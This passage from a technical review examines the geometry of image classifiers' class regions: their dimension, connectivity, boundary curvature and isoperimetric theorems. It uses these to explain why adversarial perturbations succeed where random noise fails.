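The dimensions in the 2026 study also depend on where the search begins. Static varies equally in all directions, and the participation ratio of N images of static is about D / (1 + D/N), slightly below D because the sample is finite. For a million images, this gives 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, almost the same as the reported values for ordinary networks, about 3,060 and over 130,000. An approximate calculation of the two-nearest-neighbour dimension of static gives 500 and 3,500, close to the reported 500 for CIFAR-10 and 3,450 for CLIP.

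The match is close because ordinary networks become confident so early in the search that the final images are still nearly the static they started from. The variances reported for these networks' samples are consistent with this. They cluster around 0.1 in every direction, close to the variance of static, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

A participation ratio of 3,060 therefore means that a confident region lies close to nearly every random image, but not that it fills the space. Suppose a network confidently classified images as "cat" only inside small balls of radius 0.5, scattered so that every image was within a distance of 1 of the centre of a ball. These balls could occupy less than 10^−900 of the cube, yet the search would move each starting image by less than 1 and the participation ratio would still be about 3,060. The inference from high dimension to exponentially many images is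 therefore invalid here, even if its conclusion is true.

The link between dimension and distance is partly built in for the same reason. When the final images stay close to the static, their dimension has to be high and the distance has to be short. Only long searches can produce a low dimension, but they could also end at thousands of unrelated images. The searches in the most robust networks moved a long way and ended at images that resembled one another. This resemblance is therefore a real finding, and it is more interesting because a few of the images were recognisable animals.

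It shows that the images this particular search finds lack variety. It isn't the dimension of the confident region in the strict sense. That dimension is the full 3,072 whether or not the network is robust, because a network's probabilities change continuously, so every confident image has a small ball of confident images around it.

Human categories are also full-dimensional, because they include slightly noisy copies of every photograph. A sample of clean photographs contains none of these copies. If enough were added for each photograph, each image's nearest neighbours would be other copies of the same photograph, and the two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension would rise from about 20 into the hundreds.

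The participation ratio would hardly change. Suppose the coordinates in a class have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the participation ratio is 10. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is clearly visible, raises the ratio only to about 13, because a few directions still account for most of the variation. So despite this objection, the contrast between 10 and 3,060 still holds as a statement about spread. The images people classify as cats differ mainly in broad patterns of light and colour, while those the network classifies as cats vary equally in every direction, as static does.

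The fixed 90% threshold is also a problem, because it is far above the usual confidence of hardened networks on photographs but not above that of ordinary networks. The search therefore has to find unusually convincing images for hardened networks but only typical ones for ordinary networks, which must account for some of the difference in distance and dimension. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold at, say, the median probability it gives to correctly labelled photographs.

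### Opposite results in 2022 and 2026

Fort and Ganguli worked on both the 2022 study, which used random slices, and the 2026 study, which used gradient ascent from static. The first associated high-dimensional confident regions with robustness, and the second with fragility. The 2026 paper doesn't cite the earlier one or explain the difference.

| | Fort and colleagues | Salvatore and colleagues |
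|---|---|---|
| Threshold | mostly 50% | 90% |
| Starting images | photographs of other classes | static |
| Search | within random slices of limited dimension | over the whole cube |
| Dimension | D minus the slice dimension needed for success | participation ratio and two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
| Networks | one design in 11 widths, with ordinary training | one ordinary and 17 hardened networks |
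| Robustness | random noise and CIFAR-10-C | AutoAttack within 8/255 |
| Robust networks have | higher dimension | lower dimension |

The difference in estimators is probably not the main reason. Both estimators give values above 3,000 for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, and both give lower values when a region is harder to reach. In random slices, the number of dimensions an attacker needs grows roughly with the square of the distance to the boundary. If adversarial training increases that distance tenfold, a search that needed 20 dimensions would need about 2,000. The slice method would then also give hardened networks a much lower dimension, as the 2026 result does.

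The choice of networks and the kind of robustness matter more. The networks in the 2022 comparison all had ordinary training, so their robust accuracy under AutoAttack was presumably close to zero, and they differed mainly in width. In the 2026 comparison, the main difference was adversarial training, which pushes regions of the wrong classes away from photographs. Confident regions can both grow with width and shrink with adversarial training.

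If this reading is correct, the 2022 correlation doesn't hold for all networks. Hardened networks would be exceptions, with lower-dimensional regions but better average resistance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions than ordinary networks. Ensembles were already an exception in 2022. Measuring all of these networks by both methods, at comparable thresholds, would settle the question.

The two studies agree that the confident regions of ordinary networks are easy to reach from almost anywhere in input space. This counts against the original sparsity thesis but not the relative version.

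### Making networks less confident away from photographs

To test whether large confident regions cause fragility, researchers have to shrink the regions directly and then attack the network, because comparing existing networks can't show this. The simplest way to shrink the regions is to add a class for images that depict nothing.

Nguyen's team evolved a set of fooling images, added them to the training data as a new class, trained a new network, and evolved new fooling images against that network. For handwritten digits, repeating this for 15 rounds did not help. Fooling images then made up a quarter of the training set, but the team could still evolve unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images lowered the median confidence for new ones from 88.1% to 11.7%.

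But when the team showed the retrained ImageNet network 70 recognisable pictures from a website where people breed images with the same kind of formula, the network put 45 of them in the fooling class. It had evidently learned, at least in part, to detect the style of the program that made the images rather than whether a picture shows anything. The team also did not attack photographs with small changes, so the experiment does not show whether the smaller regions made photographs any safer.

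The noise-training experiments by Goodfellow's team and by Fan and Yezzi have the same limitation, since both groups measured accuracy on clean photographs but not under attack.

Galloway and colleagues came closer to the required test. They trained a small CIFAR-10 network with a strong penalty on large weights in its first and last layers. When they started from noise and searched for images the network would confidently assign to each class, its confidence reached only 28.6% to 53.6%. The network's accuracy was 56% on clean images and about 40% (72% of its clean accuracy) under a 50-step gradient attack within 8/255. A much larger network that labelled noise with 100% confidence had 45.8% accuracy under the same attack.

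The network with the smaller confident regions was slightly less robust. But keeping 40% is impressive given that it had under 2% as many parameters and its clean accuracy was 31.7 points lower. Both networks also had adversarial training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of low confidence on noise from the effects of size and training. When Galloway's team applied stronger weight penalties to the larger design, its clean accuracy didn't exceed 30%.

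In principle, shrinking the class regions is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had a perfect detector that labeled an image "none of these" if it was farther than 3 from every photograph. The ten object regions would lose nearly all their volume, and static would be far from each of them. But an attacker never has to move an image farther than 1.74, so every adversarial example would fall within the detector's limit and still work.

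If a network that resists every attack within the limit were changed to label all static "cat" with complete confidence, its cat region would fill almost the entire cube, but its robust accuracy would stay the same. Whether a photograph has an adversarial example within the limit depends on its distance from the nearest wrong region, and the network's behaviour on static doesn't determine that distance.

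Large class regions and brittleness may still be linked in trained networks. A network uses the same weights on photographs and on static, so training it not to classify static as a cat might also make it ignore the faint patterns that attackers add to photographs. The large-region explanation would then be true of networks as people train them, though not of classifiers in general. A direct test would be to train a network to be unsure about static and other meaningless images, without showing it any attacked photographs, and then run AutoAttack on it.

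## How class regions are connected and where their boundaries lie close

A class region could come close to every photograph either as many small, disconnected pieces or as one connected region that extends in many directions. Volume and effective dimension don't distinguish these two cases. The difference matters for the sparsity thesis because a photograph in a small piece is close to the boundary in every direction, while a photograph in a large connected region may be close to it in only a few.

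### Searching for a path inside a class

Two images lie in the same piece of a class region if a continuous path joins them without the label ever changing. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, looked for such paths in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. Their search has four steps:

1. Take the midpoint between two images that have the same label.
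2. If the network gives the midpoint a different label, make the smallest change that restores the original one.
3. Check the straight lines from the midpoint to both images, at points spaced a ten-thousandth of the original distance apart.
4. If the label changes anywhere on the way, repeat the procedure on each half.

The team tested three kinds of image pair, with 1,000 pairs of each. Every pair combined an ordinary photograph with a second photograph that had the same label, a photograph of something else adversarially changed to get that label, or a random image changed in the same way. The search found a path between the two images every time, and results were similar on three deeper networks. On average, the paths had about ten intermediate points and were only 0.01% longer than a straight line.

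A path that short can stray from the straight line by at most 0.7% of the distance between its ends. Two random points in the ImageNet cube are about 158 apart, so the path would stray by at most 1.1, less than a fifth of the longest change that the usual 4/255 limit allows. The corrections in step 2 are therefore as slight as adversarial changes, and the search finds them in much the same way. This probably explains why the search never failed. If a slight change can move almost any image into almost any class, it can also repair almost any gap in a path. The regions do seem to be connected, but some of the connections may exist because the classifiers are brittle.

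In the adversarial pairs, a photograph of something else that has been altered so that the network labels it "puma", for example, lies in the same connected region as real photographs of pumas. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets.

The regions are not convex, however. A random mixture of two images with the same label keeps that label about 80% of the time, and *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, the preprint of the same study, reports that mixtures of five or more images usually lose it. One straight line between two photographs of the same class crossed four other regions. A low-dimensional slice can therefore show several separate pieces of a region that is connected in the full space. *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space* (2025) finds that the number of such pieces correlates with the generalisation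 gap, the difference between a network's performance on training images and on new ones. Fragments in a slice may indicate an irregular boundary even when the whole region is connected.

### Detours, loops and blind spots

Vrabel, Shem-Ur and colleagues (2024), in *Input Space Mode Connectivity in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how hard it is to connect different kinds of image by a path of low loss. They drew a straight line between two images that GoogLeNet, another ImageNet classifier, assigned to the same class with high confidence, found the point on it with the highest loss, and lowered the loss there by moving at right angles to the line. One such detour was enough to connect two photographs of jackfruit, while paths to adversarial examples needed several.

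The highest loss on the straight line between two photographs averaged 2.27, which corresponds to a class probability of about 10%. Between a photograph and an adversarial example, it averaged 5.82, or a probability of about 0.3%. Each average covers 5,000 pairs. Adversarial examples therefore seem to lie in the same region as photographs of the class they are mistaken for, but in a part that is harder to reach in a straight line.

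Connectedness may have little to do with learning. Vrabel's team conjectures that even untrained networks have connected regions, based on percolation theory, which studies when randomly chosen cells of a grid join up. In a D-dimensional grid, the chosen cells form one giant cluster once their share exceeds about 1/(2D). For CIFAR-10 this threshold is 0.016%, while the average class in a ten-class network occupies 10% of the space. The comparison suggests that a set occupying a sizeable share of a high-dimensional space would probably be connected, although class regions aren't random collections of cells.

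A connected region can still have holes. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) joined four images of a class in a loop and tried to span the loop with a surface that stayed inside the region. They divided the surface into ever smaller patches and corrected points that had the wrong label. The method filled all 6,000 loops in six ImageNet networks and all 2,000 in two trained CIFAR-100 networks. They also tested untrained networks, after adjusting the scores so that enough different labels appeared, and there the method filled only 877 of 1,520 loops. Training therefore seems to make regions simpler, whether or not it makes them connected.

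Swaminathan and Akgün tested the method on an artificial region with a known hole. It correctly failed when the hole's radius was at least half a brightness step per coordinate, the resolution of the method, and missed smaller holes. For CIFAR-sized images, that resolution is a distance of about 0.11, which is as large as many successful attacks on ordinary networks, so the surfaces could easily pass over structure that matters to an attacker. Loops also catch only on certain obstacles. A loop of string catches on a pole but slips off a ball, and in D dimensions an obstacle has to extend in at least D − 2 directions to catch a loop. The experiment therefore can't rule out isolated pockets of error, because every loop could still be filled if they were there.

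Class regions also extend into pictures of other things. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) altered a photograph of one class, such as a goose, step by step towards a photograph of another, such as a terrier. From each step they removed the component that would change the network's confidence in "goose", then added a small correction to keep that confidence high. They did this for about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each. The final images looked almost exactly like the targets, but an ordinary ResNet-50 still gave them the original label. The straight lines from each starting photograph to its final images form a star, and the probability of the original label along these lines averaged 0.96.

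The arms of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 stopped farther from the target photographs than those of the ordinary network. Their final images differed from the targets by 0.029 per coordinate (root mean square), compared with 0.008 for the ordinary network, or L2 distances of about 11 and 3. The usual limit on adversarial perturbations allows an L2 distance of at most 6.09. In triangles between a starting photograph and two final images, the adversarially trained network also had higher average confidence in the original class, at 0.83 against 0.56. In a second network design, adversarial training went with lower average confidence, at 0.59 against 0.68. At least one adversarially trained network therefore has class regions that fill more of these triangles but end farther from photographs of other classes, which the large-region explanation does not easily account for.

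### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

The 2018 study by Fawzi and colleagues also measured how sharply the boundary curves in each direction at the point nearest to an image. The team did this for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and clearly curved in a few, which were largely the same from one image to the next. The directions in which it curves most look like small, localised edge patterns.

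The team collected the 200 most important shared directions, which are 6.5% of the total, and calculated how much of various changes lies within them:

| Type of change | Share of its length in the 200 directions | Share of its squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 6% |
| Difference between two photographs | 0.10 | 1% |
| Adversarial change | 0.64 | 41% |

The figures are for LeNet, and the other network's are similar. Random noise has √(200/3,072) of its length in the 200 directions, as chance predicts. Adversarial changes concentrate in these directions, while photographs hardly differ from one another along them. This explains how a long straight path between two photographs can stay inside a region that a very short adversarial change can leave. Noise confined to the 200 directions also caused far more errors than noise in the remaining ones.

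Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, point out that earlier studies, including those by Fawzi's co-authors, used conflicting formulas for curvature. Using their own formula, they still find that the decision boundary curves more along attack directions than along random ones. In ordinary networks, the boundary tends to bend away from the photograph rather than around it, and adversarial training flattens the boundary.

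Paiton's team also counted the directions in which the boundary is close. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, the team searched for the shortest change that altered the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to the first, and so on until it had 50 mutually perpendicular directions. The table shows how many of the 100 images got a wrong label within a given L2 distance. These counts are converted from the accuracies in the paper.

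| Distance | Ordinary network, 1st direction | Ordinary network, 10th direction | Hardened network, 1st direction | Hardened network, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

If the boundaries with the nine other classes were all flat, an exact search could find at most nine such directions, because any further direction would run parallel to all nine boundaries. The team found 50 for every image, so unless the search was very inexact, the boundary must bend in dozens of directions near photographs. Fifty is still less than 2% of the 3,072 dimensions, which is consistent with a boundary that is flat in most directions.

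The boundary also stays close between these directions. When Paiton and colleagues tested random mixtures of them, the distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with the number of directions in the mixture. But they measured only boundary points inside the cube, which excluded up to 60% of the mixtures for the ordinary network.

### Why large random noise seldom changes a label

Suppose the boundary near a photograph is flat and lies at a distance r. Let n be the unit vector pointing straight at it. An attacker who knows n needs a change of length r. A step of length L in a random direction u crosses the boundary only if L(u·n) is greater than r, where u·n is the component of u along n.

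The squares of the components of u along D perpendicular directions add up to 1. Since no direction is special, each square averages 1/D. The random step therefore typically moves the image only

L / √D

towards or away from the boundary. For CIFAR-10, √D is 55.4, so L has to be about 55 times r before the typical movement equals r. Even then the step crosses the boundary only about 16% of the time, because half of all steps go the other way and many others fall short. For ImageNet the factor is 388.

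A random step of length L crosses a boundary at distance r with probability close to 1 − Φ(r√D/L), where D is the number of input dimensions and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. If a CIFAR-10 photograph is 0.1 from a boundary, a random step of 1.74, the longest that the 8/255 limit allows, changes its label about 0.07% of the time. An attacker who steps straight toward the boundary changes the label every time with a step about one seventeenth as long.

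Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared adversarial and random changes on real networks. They trained small networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found adversarial changes for about 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of these images. When the random changes were up to five times as long as the adversarial one, at least one of the 2,000 changed the network's label for 2.57% of the images. At ten times the length, the figure was 40.57%. For two ImageNet networks, the figures at ten times the length were 2.5% and 1.4%.

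Noise is thus far weaker than an attack, but not as weak as the flat-boundary formula implies. Under that formula, a random change ten times as long as the attack's would succeed on a CIFAR-10 image with a probability of about 1.5 × 10^−8, so 2,000 such changes would alter the label of only 0.003% of the images. One likely reason more labels changed is that the attack didn't find the nearest boundary point. If its change was 1.7 times as long as necessary, 2,000 random tries would probably include a success. For ImageNet, the attack's change would have to be about twelve times as long as necessary, so the boundary there may well bend towards the photograph at greater distances.

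Sutton's team also describes a case in which random noise causes errors too, which happens if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows. The observed pattern of errors under attack but not under random noise therefore requires photographs to lie at a distance from the boundary that is small enough for an attacker to cross but large compared with L/√D.

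Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, extends the argument from a single flat boundary to whole networks. In a ReLU network, each neuron outputs zero if its weighted sum is negative and otherwise passes the sum on unchanged. Such a network with n neurons divides image space into convex pieces, each with at most n flat faces and a single label throughout. For one face at a distance a, Kůrková proves that a random step of length L crosses it with a probability of at most exp(−a²D/(2L²)). The probability of leaving a piece whose nearest face is at a distance a is therefore at most

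n · exp( −a²D / (2L²) )

The number of neurons has little effect on this bound. For a CIFAR-sized image, the bound is informative when *L* is below 14.9*a* in a network with 1,000 neurons, and below 11.5*a* in one with 100,000. But *a* is the distance to the nearest face of any kind, and most faces only mark where a neuron switches on or off, with no change of label. In a large network, some face probably lies extremely close to every photograph, so the guarantee covers only very short steps. The theorem confirms that random testing is a poor way to find adversarial examples, but it doesn't predict how much noise it takes to change a real network's label.

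### Attacks restricted to some directions

An attack restricted to d randomly chosen directions falls between random noise and an unrestricted attack. By the 2016 formula from Fawzi and colleagues, its perturbation must be about √(D/d) times as long as an unrestricted one to change the predicted class, where D is the number of input dimensions. For CIFAR-10, this factor rises from 1 with all 3,072 directions to 55 with a single direction, which is the random noise case. The same nearby boundary therefore accounts for the effects of both random noise and the strongest attack.

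Godfrey and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, allowing changes to only some of the input coordinates. The attack's success rate dropped significantly only when they allowed changes to fewer than about 10% of the coordinates. Under their rule for L-infinity attacks, restricting changes to 10% of the coordinates is equivalent to cutting the limit on the size of the changes to a tenth. Most photographs must therefore have had a misclassified image well within the full limit.

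The choice of directions matters more than their number. An attack restricted to 200 random directions must be about 3.9 times as long as an unrestricted one to cross a flat boundary in the CIFAR-10 cube. An attack restricted to the 200 shared directions from the 2018 study, which contain 0.64 of the length of a typical adversarial change, must be only about 1.6 times as long.

### Islands, boxes and broad regions

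The classifier's robustness to random noise rules out a class region shaped like a small, isolated ball, because any step longer than the radius would leave it. It also rules out a thin sheet around the photographs, as in the original sparsity thesis, because a random step is almost perpendicular to a 20-dimensional sheet and would leave it.

But it doesn't rule out every kind of island. Suppose the photograph sits at the centre of a box whose faces are at a distance r in each of the 3,072 dimensions. The corners are 55r away, and a random step tends to point toward them rather than the faces because its length is spread so evenly over the coordinates.

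| Length of random step | Leaves a ball of radius r | Leaves a box with every face at distance r | Crosses a single flat boundary at distance r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5r | always | practically never | practically never |
| 10r | always | 0.01% | 0.0000015% |
| 15r | always | about 50% | 0.01% |
| 20r | always | practically always | 0.3% |

Tests with noise ten times as long as the attack can't distinguish the box from the single boundary, but tests with longer noise can. In the handwritten-digit test by Szegedy and colleagues, about half of the labels stayed the same under noise sixteen times as strong as the attacks. With 784 pixels, noise of that strength would cross a single flat boundary about 4% of the time and would almost never stay inside a box. About 17 independent flat boundaries at the attack distance would produce an error rate of one half, as would fewer boundaries if they were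 closer than the attacks suggest. This rough estimate, for one old network, suggests a region that is broad in most directions and narrow in a few.

The path experiments support the same conclusion, since a small box around each photograph could not contain an almost straight route to another photograph of the class. In the sparsity thesis, "small" therefore can't refer to the whole region or to its extent in a typical direction. It can only mean that the region is thin along a limited set of directions in which photographs hardly differ from one another.

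## What theorems say about region size and distance to error

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a region can contain a small share of all points and still be close to nearly every other point. Since 2018, several research groups have used this fact to prove that most images must lie close to an error or a class boundary, however the classifier is designed. Their theorems bear on the sparsity thesis because they relate a region's size to its distance from other points. But each theorem makes an assumption about which images count, and photographs don't fit these assumptions well.

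### Why half of the cube is close to everything

In a random CIFAR-sized image, each of the 3,072 coordinates is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.289. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.289/√3,072, or 0.0052, which is 1.3 steps on the 0–255 scale. Nearly all random images therefore have an average brightness close to 0.5. If we call the half of the cube with an average above 0.5 the bright half, 99% of random images lie in it or within an L2 distance of 0.67 from it. By comparison, two random images are typically 22.6 apart.

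Any other set that fills half of the cube is nearly as close to most of it. This is called concentration of measure, where "measure" means volume or probability. The proofs rely on isoperimetric inequalities. According to the oldest of these, the disc has the shortest perimeter of all flat shapes with a given area, so adding a thin border increases its area the least. To prove that every set of a given size comes close to most of a space, mathematicians look for the set that grows least when widened and show that even that set covers almost all of the space after a little widening.

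The simplest case is Gaussian space, where each coordinate of a random point follows the standard bell curve. There the slowest-growing set is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Let A be any set with probability Φ(a), and let A_ε contain every point within a distance ε of A. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, proved in the 1970s, is

P(A_ε) ≥ Φ(a + ε)

A set with a probability of 0.1 has a = −1.28. Widening it by about 3.6 brings a + ε to 2.33, which guarantees that it covers at least 99% of the space. A typical point in 3,072 dimensions is about 55 from the centre, so 3.6 is comparatively short. This result holds for regions of any shape, whereas the model of Salvatore and colleagues assumes ellipsoids.

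In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) extend the inequality to the cube by replacing each normally distributed coordinate t with Φ(t), which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. This shrinks every distance to at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, of its original length, so the guaranteed distances shrink by the same factor.

| Share of the space in the set | Widening that covers 99% of Gaussian space | Widening that covers 99% of the cube |
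|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| 10^−9 | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| 10^−100 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| 10^−900 | 66.6 | 26.6 |

The last row is uninformative, because 26.6 is more than the typical distance between two random images.

These distances are upper limits that grow as the set shrinks, so a smaller error region may lie farther away. One class's region is an error region for images of all other classes, so a network's cat region could end up farther from photographs of dogs if it shrank. The sparsity thesis suggests the opposite, that brittleness gets worse as learned regions shrink. But a small region can also be close, as the earlier example of the box with sides of 0.99 shows.

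### A few errors on a sphere

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, applied isoperimetry to an artificial task. Points lie evenly spread on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. The theorem covers any classifier that labels a share p of the inner sphere correctly, where p is at least 0.5 but less than 1. Up to a constant factor, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on that sphere is at most

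Φ^(−1)(p) / √n

where Φ^(−1)(p) is the value of t at which Φ(t) equals p. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, this comes to about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are about 1.41 apart. To double the distance, a classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

A network trained on 50 million points in 500 dimensions made no errors on 20 million random test points, but a gradient search along the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Networks of three designs stayed close to the theoretical limit whenever their error rate was high enough to measure. The theorem applies to any classifier that makes errors. A network whose design suits spheres made no errors at all when given unlimited training data. With a million training points, the same design had adversarial examples even though its estimated error rate was far below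 one in a billion.

*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) extends the bound to other distributions, including bell curves that are wider in some directions than in others. Real images vary far more unevenly than points on a sphere, so the direction in which errors lie can matter more than how many there are. Gilmer's team showed this with two hypothetical error regions for handwritten digits, each with a flat boundary. The first contained 1% of the digits and lay along a direction in which digits vary greatly. Its average distance from a digit was 6.59. The second contained only 0.01% of the digits but lay along a direction in which they hardly vary, and its average distance was 0.084, almost eighty times closer.

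An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had an average distance to error of 1.3. So, given the spread of the digits, a network could have a similar error rate with errors about five times as far away.

### Classes that spread through the cube

The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues allows the images of a class to be unevenly distributed in the cube. It depends on a constant U_c, the highest density that class c reaches anywhere. U_c is 1 if the images of the class spread evenly over the whole cube, and 1/V if they spread evenly over a part with volume V. The classifier can be anything that divides the cube into class regions, provided that the region for class c fills at most half of it. For a random image of class c, the probability that the classifier mislabels it or gives another label to some point within an L2 distance ε is at least

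1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The published formula has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues identify as a misprint for π. The proof expands the set of points outside the class region by a distance ε. Because that set fills at least half of the cube, the expansion leaves a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) uncovered. If the class has density at most U_c, the fraction of its images in the uncovered volume is at most U_c exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

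As long as the class region fills no more than half of the cube, its volume doesn't appear in the formula. The guarantee depends instead on how widely the images of the class spread. At a distance of 1.74, the largest change that the usual CIFAR-10 limit allows, the guarantee disappears once U_c exceeds about 150,000. If the images of a class lie on a low-dimensional manifold, U_c is infinite.

More pixels do not automatically strengthen the guarantee of vulnerability. Shafahi's team enlarged handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling the side length doubles the L2 distance at which every classifier must be vulnerable. Tanay and Griffin had measured much the same pattern with a linear classifier. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule, but ordinary networks became easier to fool at higher resolution. Shafahi's team attributes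 this to weak training.

The team also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 coordinates. Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The team attributes this to CIFAR-10 classes being more varied and therefore having a lower U_c. That would make wide classes more vulnerable, contrary to the sparsity thesis. But the team didn't measure U_c, and there are other reasons why telling cats from dogs is harder than telling digits apart.

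### Typical members of a small class

The theorem by Dai and Gifford, which counts every possible image equally, applies to all classes but one, since only one class can contain more than half of all images. Besides the L2 limits of 2.1 and 3.7 given earlier, it limits how many coordinates an attacker has to change. For all but a share r of the class, the number is at most

2 + √( D · ln(2/r) / 2 )

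For 99% of a class, this is 92 of the 3,072 coordinates for CIFAR-10 and about 630 of the 150,528 for ImageNet.

These limits assume the worst case, a class with half of all images. An intermediate step in the proof gives tighter limits for smaller classes. At most 32% of points lie a distance of more than 1 from the class's edge if the class fills half of the cube, and at most 0.13% do if it fills a billionth. This is the theorems' best support for the sparsity thesis, because typical members of a smaller class are guaranteed to be closer to its edge.

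But typical members lie near the surface, as in the earlier example of the ball, while photographs could lie near the centre. In *High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples*, Dube (2018) states that a random point in an n-dimensional ball of radius R is on average R/(n + 1) from the surface. In 3,072 dimensions this is 0.03% of the radius, whatever the ball's size.

### Reaching a chosen class

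In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues extended the theorem for the cube to targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular wrong label. They assume that the images of the original class have a density of at most U_i, and that every class region fills at least a share V_0 of the cube, regardless of the number of dimensions. With a probability of at least 1 − U_i · exp(−πε²), a random image of the original class then lies in the target region or within a distance of

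ε + √( ln(1/V_0) / π )

from it. The second term is the extra distance for choosing the label. It is 0.86 if the smallest region fills a tenth of the cube, 1.5 for a thousandth and 2.6 for a billionth. Because this term stays fixed while the typical distance between images grows with resolution, targeted attacks should become almost as easy as untargeted ones.

The team considers a fixed V_0 reasonable because the average region of a network with m classes fills 1/m of the cube. But the smallest region could be much smaller, as suggested by Goodfellow and colleagues' noise test, in which the network never predicted five of the classes.

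Experiments on photographs of 30 kinds of food agree with the theorem only in part. For the most robust network, the L2 length of the perturbation needed to fool it on 90% of images was 2.0 at 64 by 64 pixels and 5.2 at 400 by 400, converted from the paper's mean squared errors. Targeted attacks needed 3.7 and 8.5 at the same resolutions. The ratio of targeted to untargeted length fell from 1.9 to 1.6, as predicted, but the difference rose from 1.7 to 3.2, whereas the theorem's extra term for 30 equal regions is 1.0 at every resolution. For photographs, the extra length needed to reach a chosen label evidently depends on more than the volume of the target region.

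| Theorem | Images that count | Condition on the classifier | Size that sets the guaranteed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Points spread evenly on a sphere | Makes some errors | Volume of the error region, as a share of the sphere |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Images of a class with density up to U_c | Class region fills at most half of the cube | Spread of the data |
| Dai and Gifford | All possible images in the class, equally | Class contains at most half of all images | Volume of the class region |
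| Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues | Images of a class with density up to U_i | Every region fills at least V_0 | Spread of the original class and volume of the target region |

### Guaranteed distances and measured ones

Even for random images, the theorems explain little of what happens under the usual L-infinity limit of 8/255. If a class region fills a tenth of the cube, the sharper form of the bound by Shafahi and colleagues guarantees only that at least 13% of its points can be pushed out within that limit. For a region that fills half of the cube, the guarantee falls to 6%, and a trivial classifier that checks whether one coordinate is below 0.5 is no more vulnerable than that. By contrast, AutoAttack fools ordinary networks on every test photograph.

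On the earlier generous estimate, a trillion photographs and their recognisable variants fill less than 10^−912 of the cube. U_c is then above 10^912, and the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 26, which is again too large a distance to be informative.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reach the same conclusion from their fitted boxes. For the vegetable seeds at 32 by 32 pixels, the theorem applies only to changes with a mean squared error above about 0.25, equivalent to changing every coordinate by half the brightness range. Typical attacks in their experiments have a mean squared error between 10^−6 and 10^−4, or 0.26 to 2.6 brightness steps per coordinate. The fitted boxes are rough, but no plausible correction to them would make the theorem apply to attacks this small.

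Bounds based on more realistic descriptions of the data come closer to the measured distances but are still far from them. In *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) assumed that a smooth function produces images from 100 normally distributed numbers, as in many image generators, and applied the Gaussian inequality to those numbers. They found that any classifier must be vulnerable, on a quarter of CIFAR-like images, to some change of at most 10% of the image's length. The measured figure was about 0.02% for two ordinary networks and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was ten times as robust and still far below the limit, so the limit was not what made the ordinary networks fragile. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise treats the sphere theorem as a warning about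 geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

### Noise around one photograph

Isoperimetry applies most directly to noisy copies of a single photograph, because their distribution is known exactly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate and measured the share μ of copies that a network mislabelled. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, when μ is below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ^(−1)(μ), with equality when the boundary is flat. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.1 has a length of about 5.5, but if the network mislabels 1% of the copies, the median distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.23.

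The measured distances for five CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to this limit. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, but the distances for most clean photographs roughly followed the same formula, as they would if the boundary were flat. The formula fit the adversarially trained network least well, with errors farther away than predicted.

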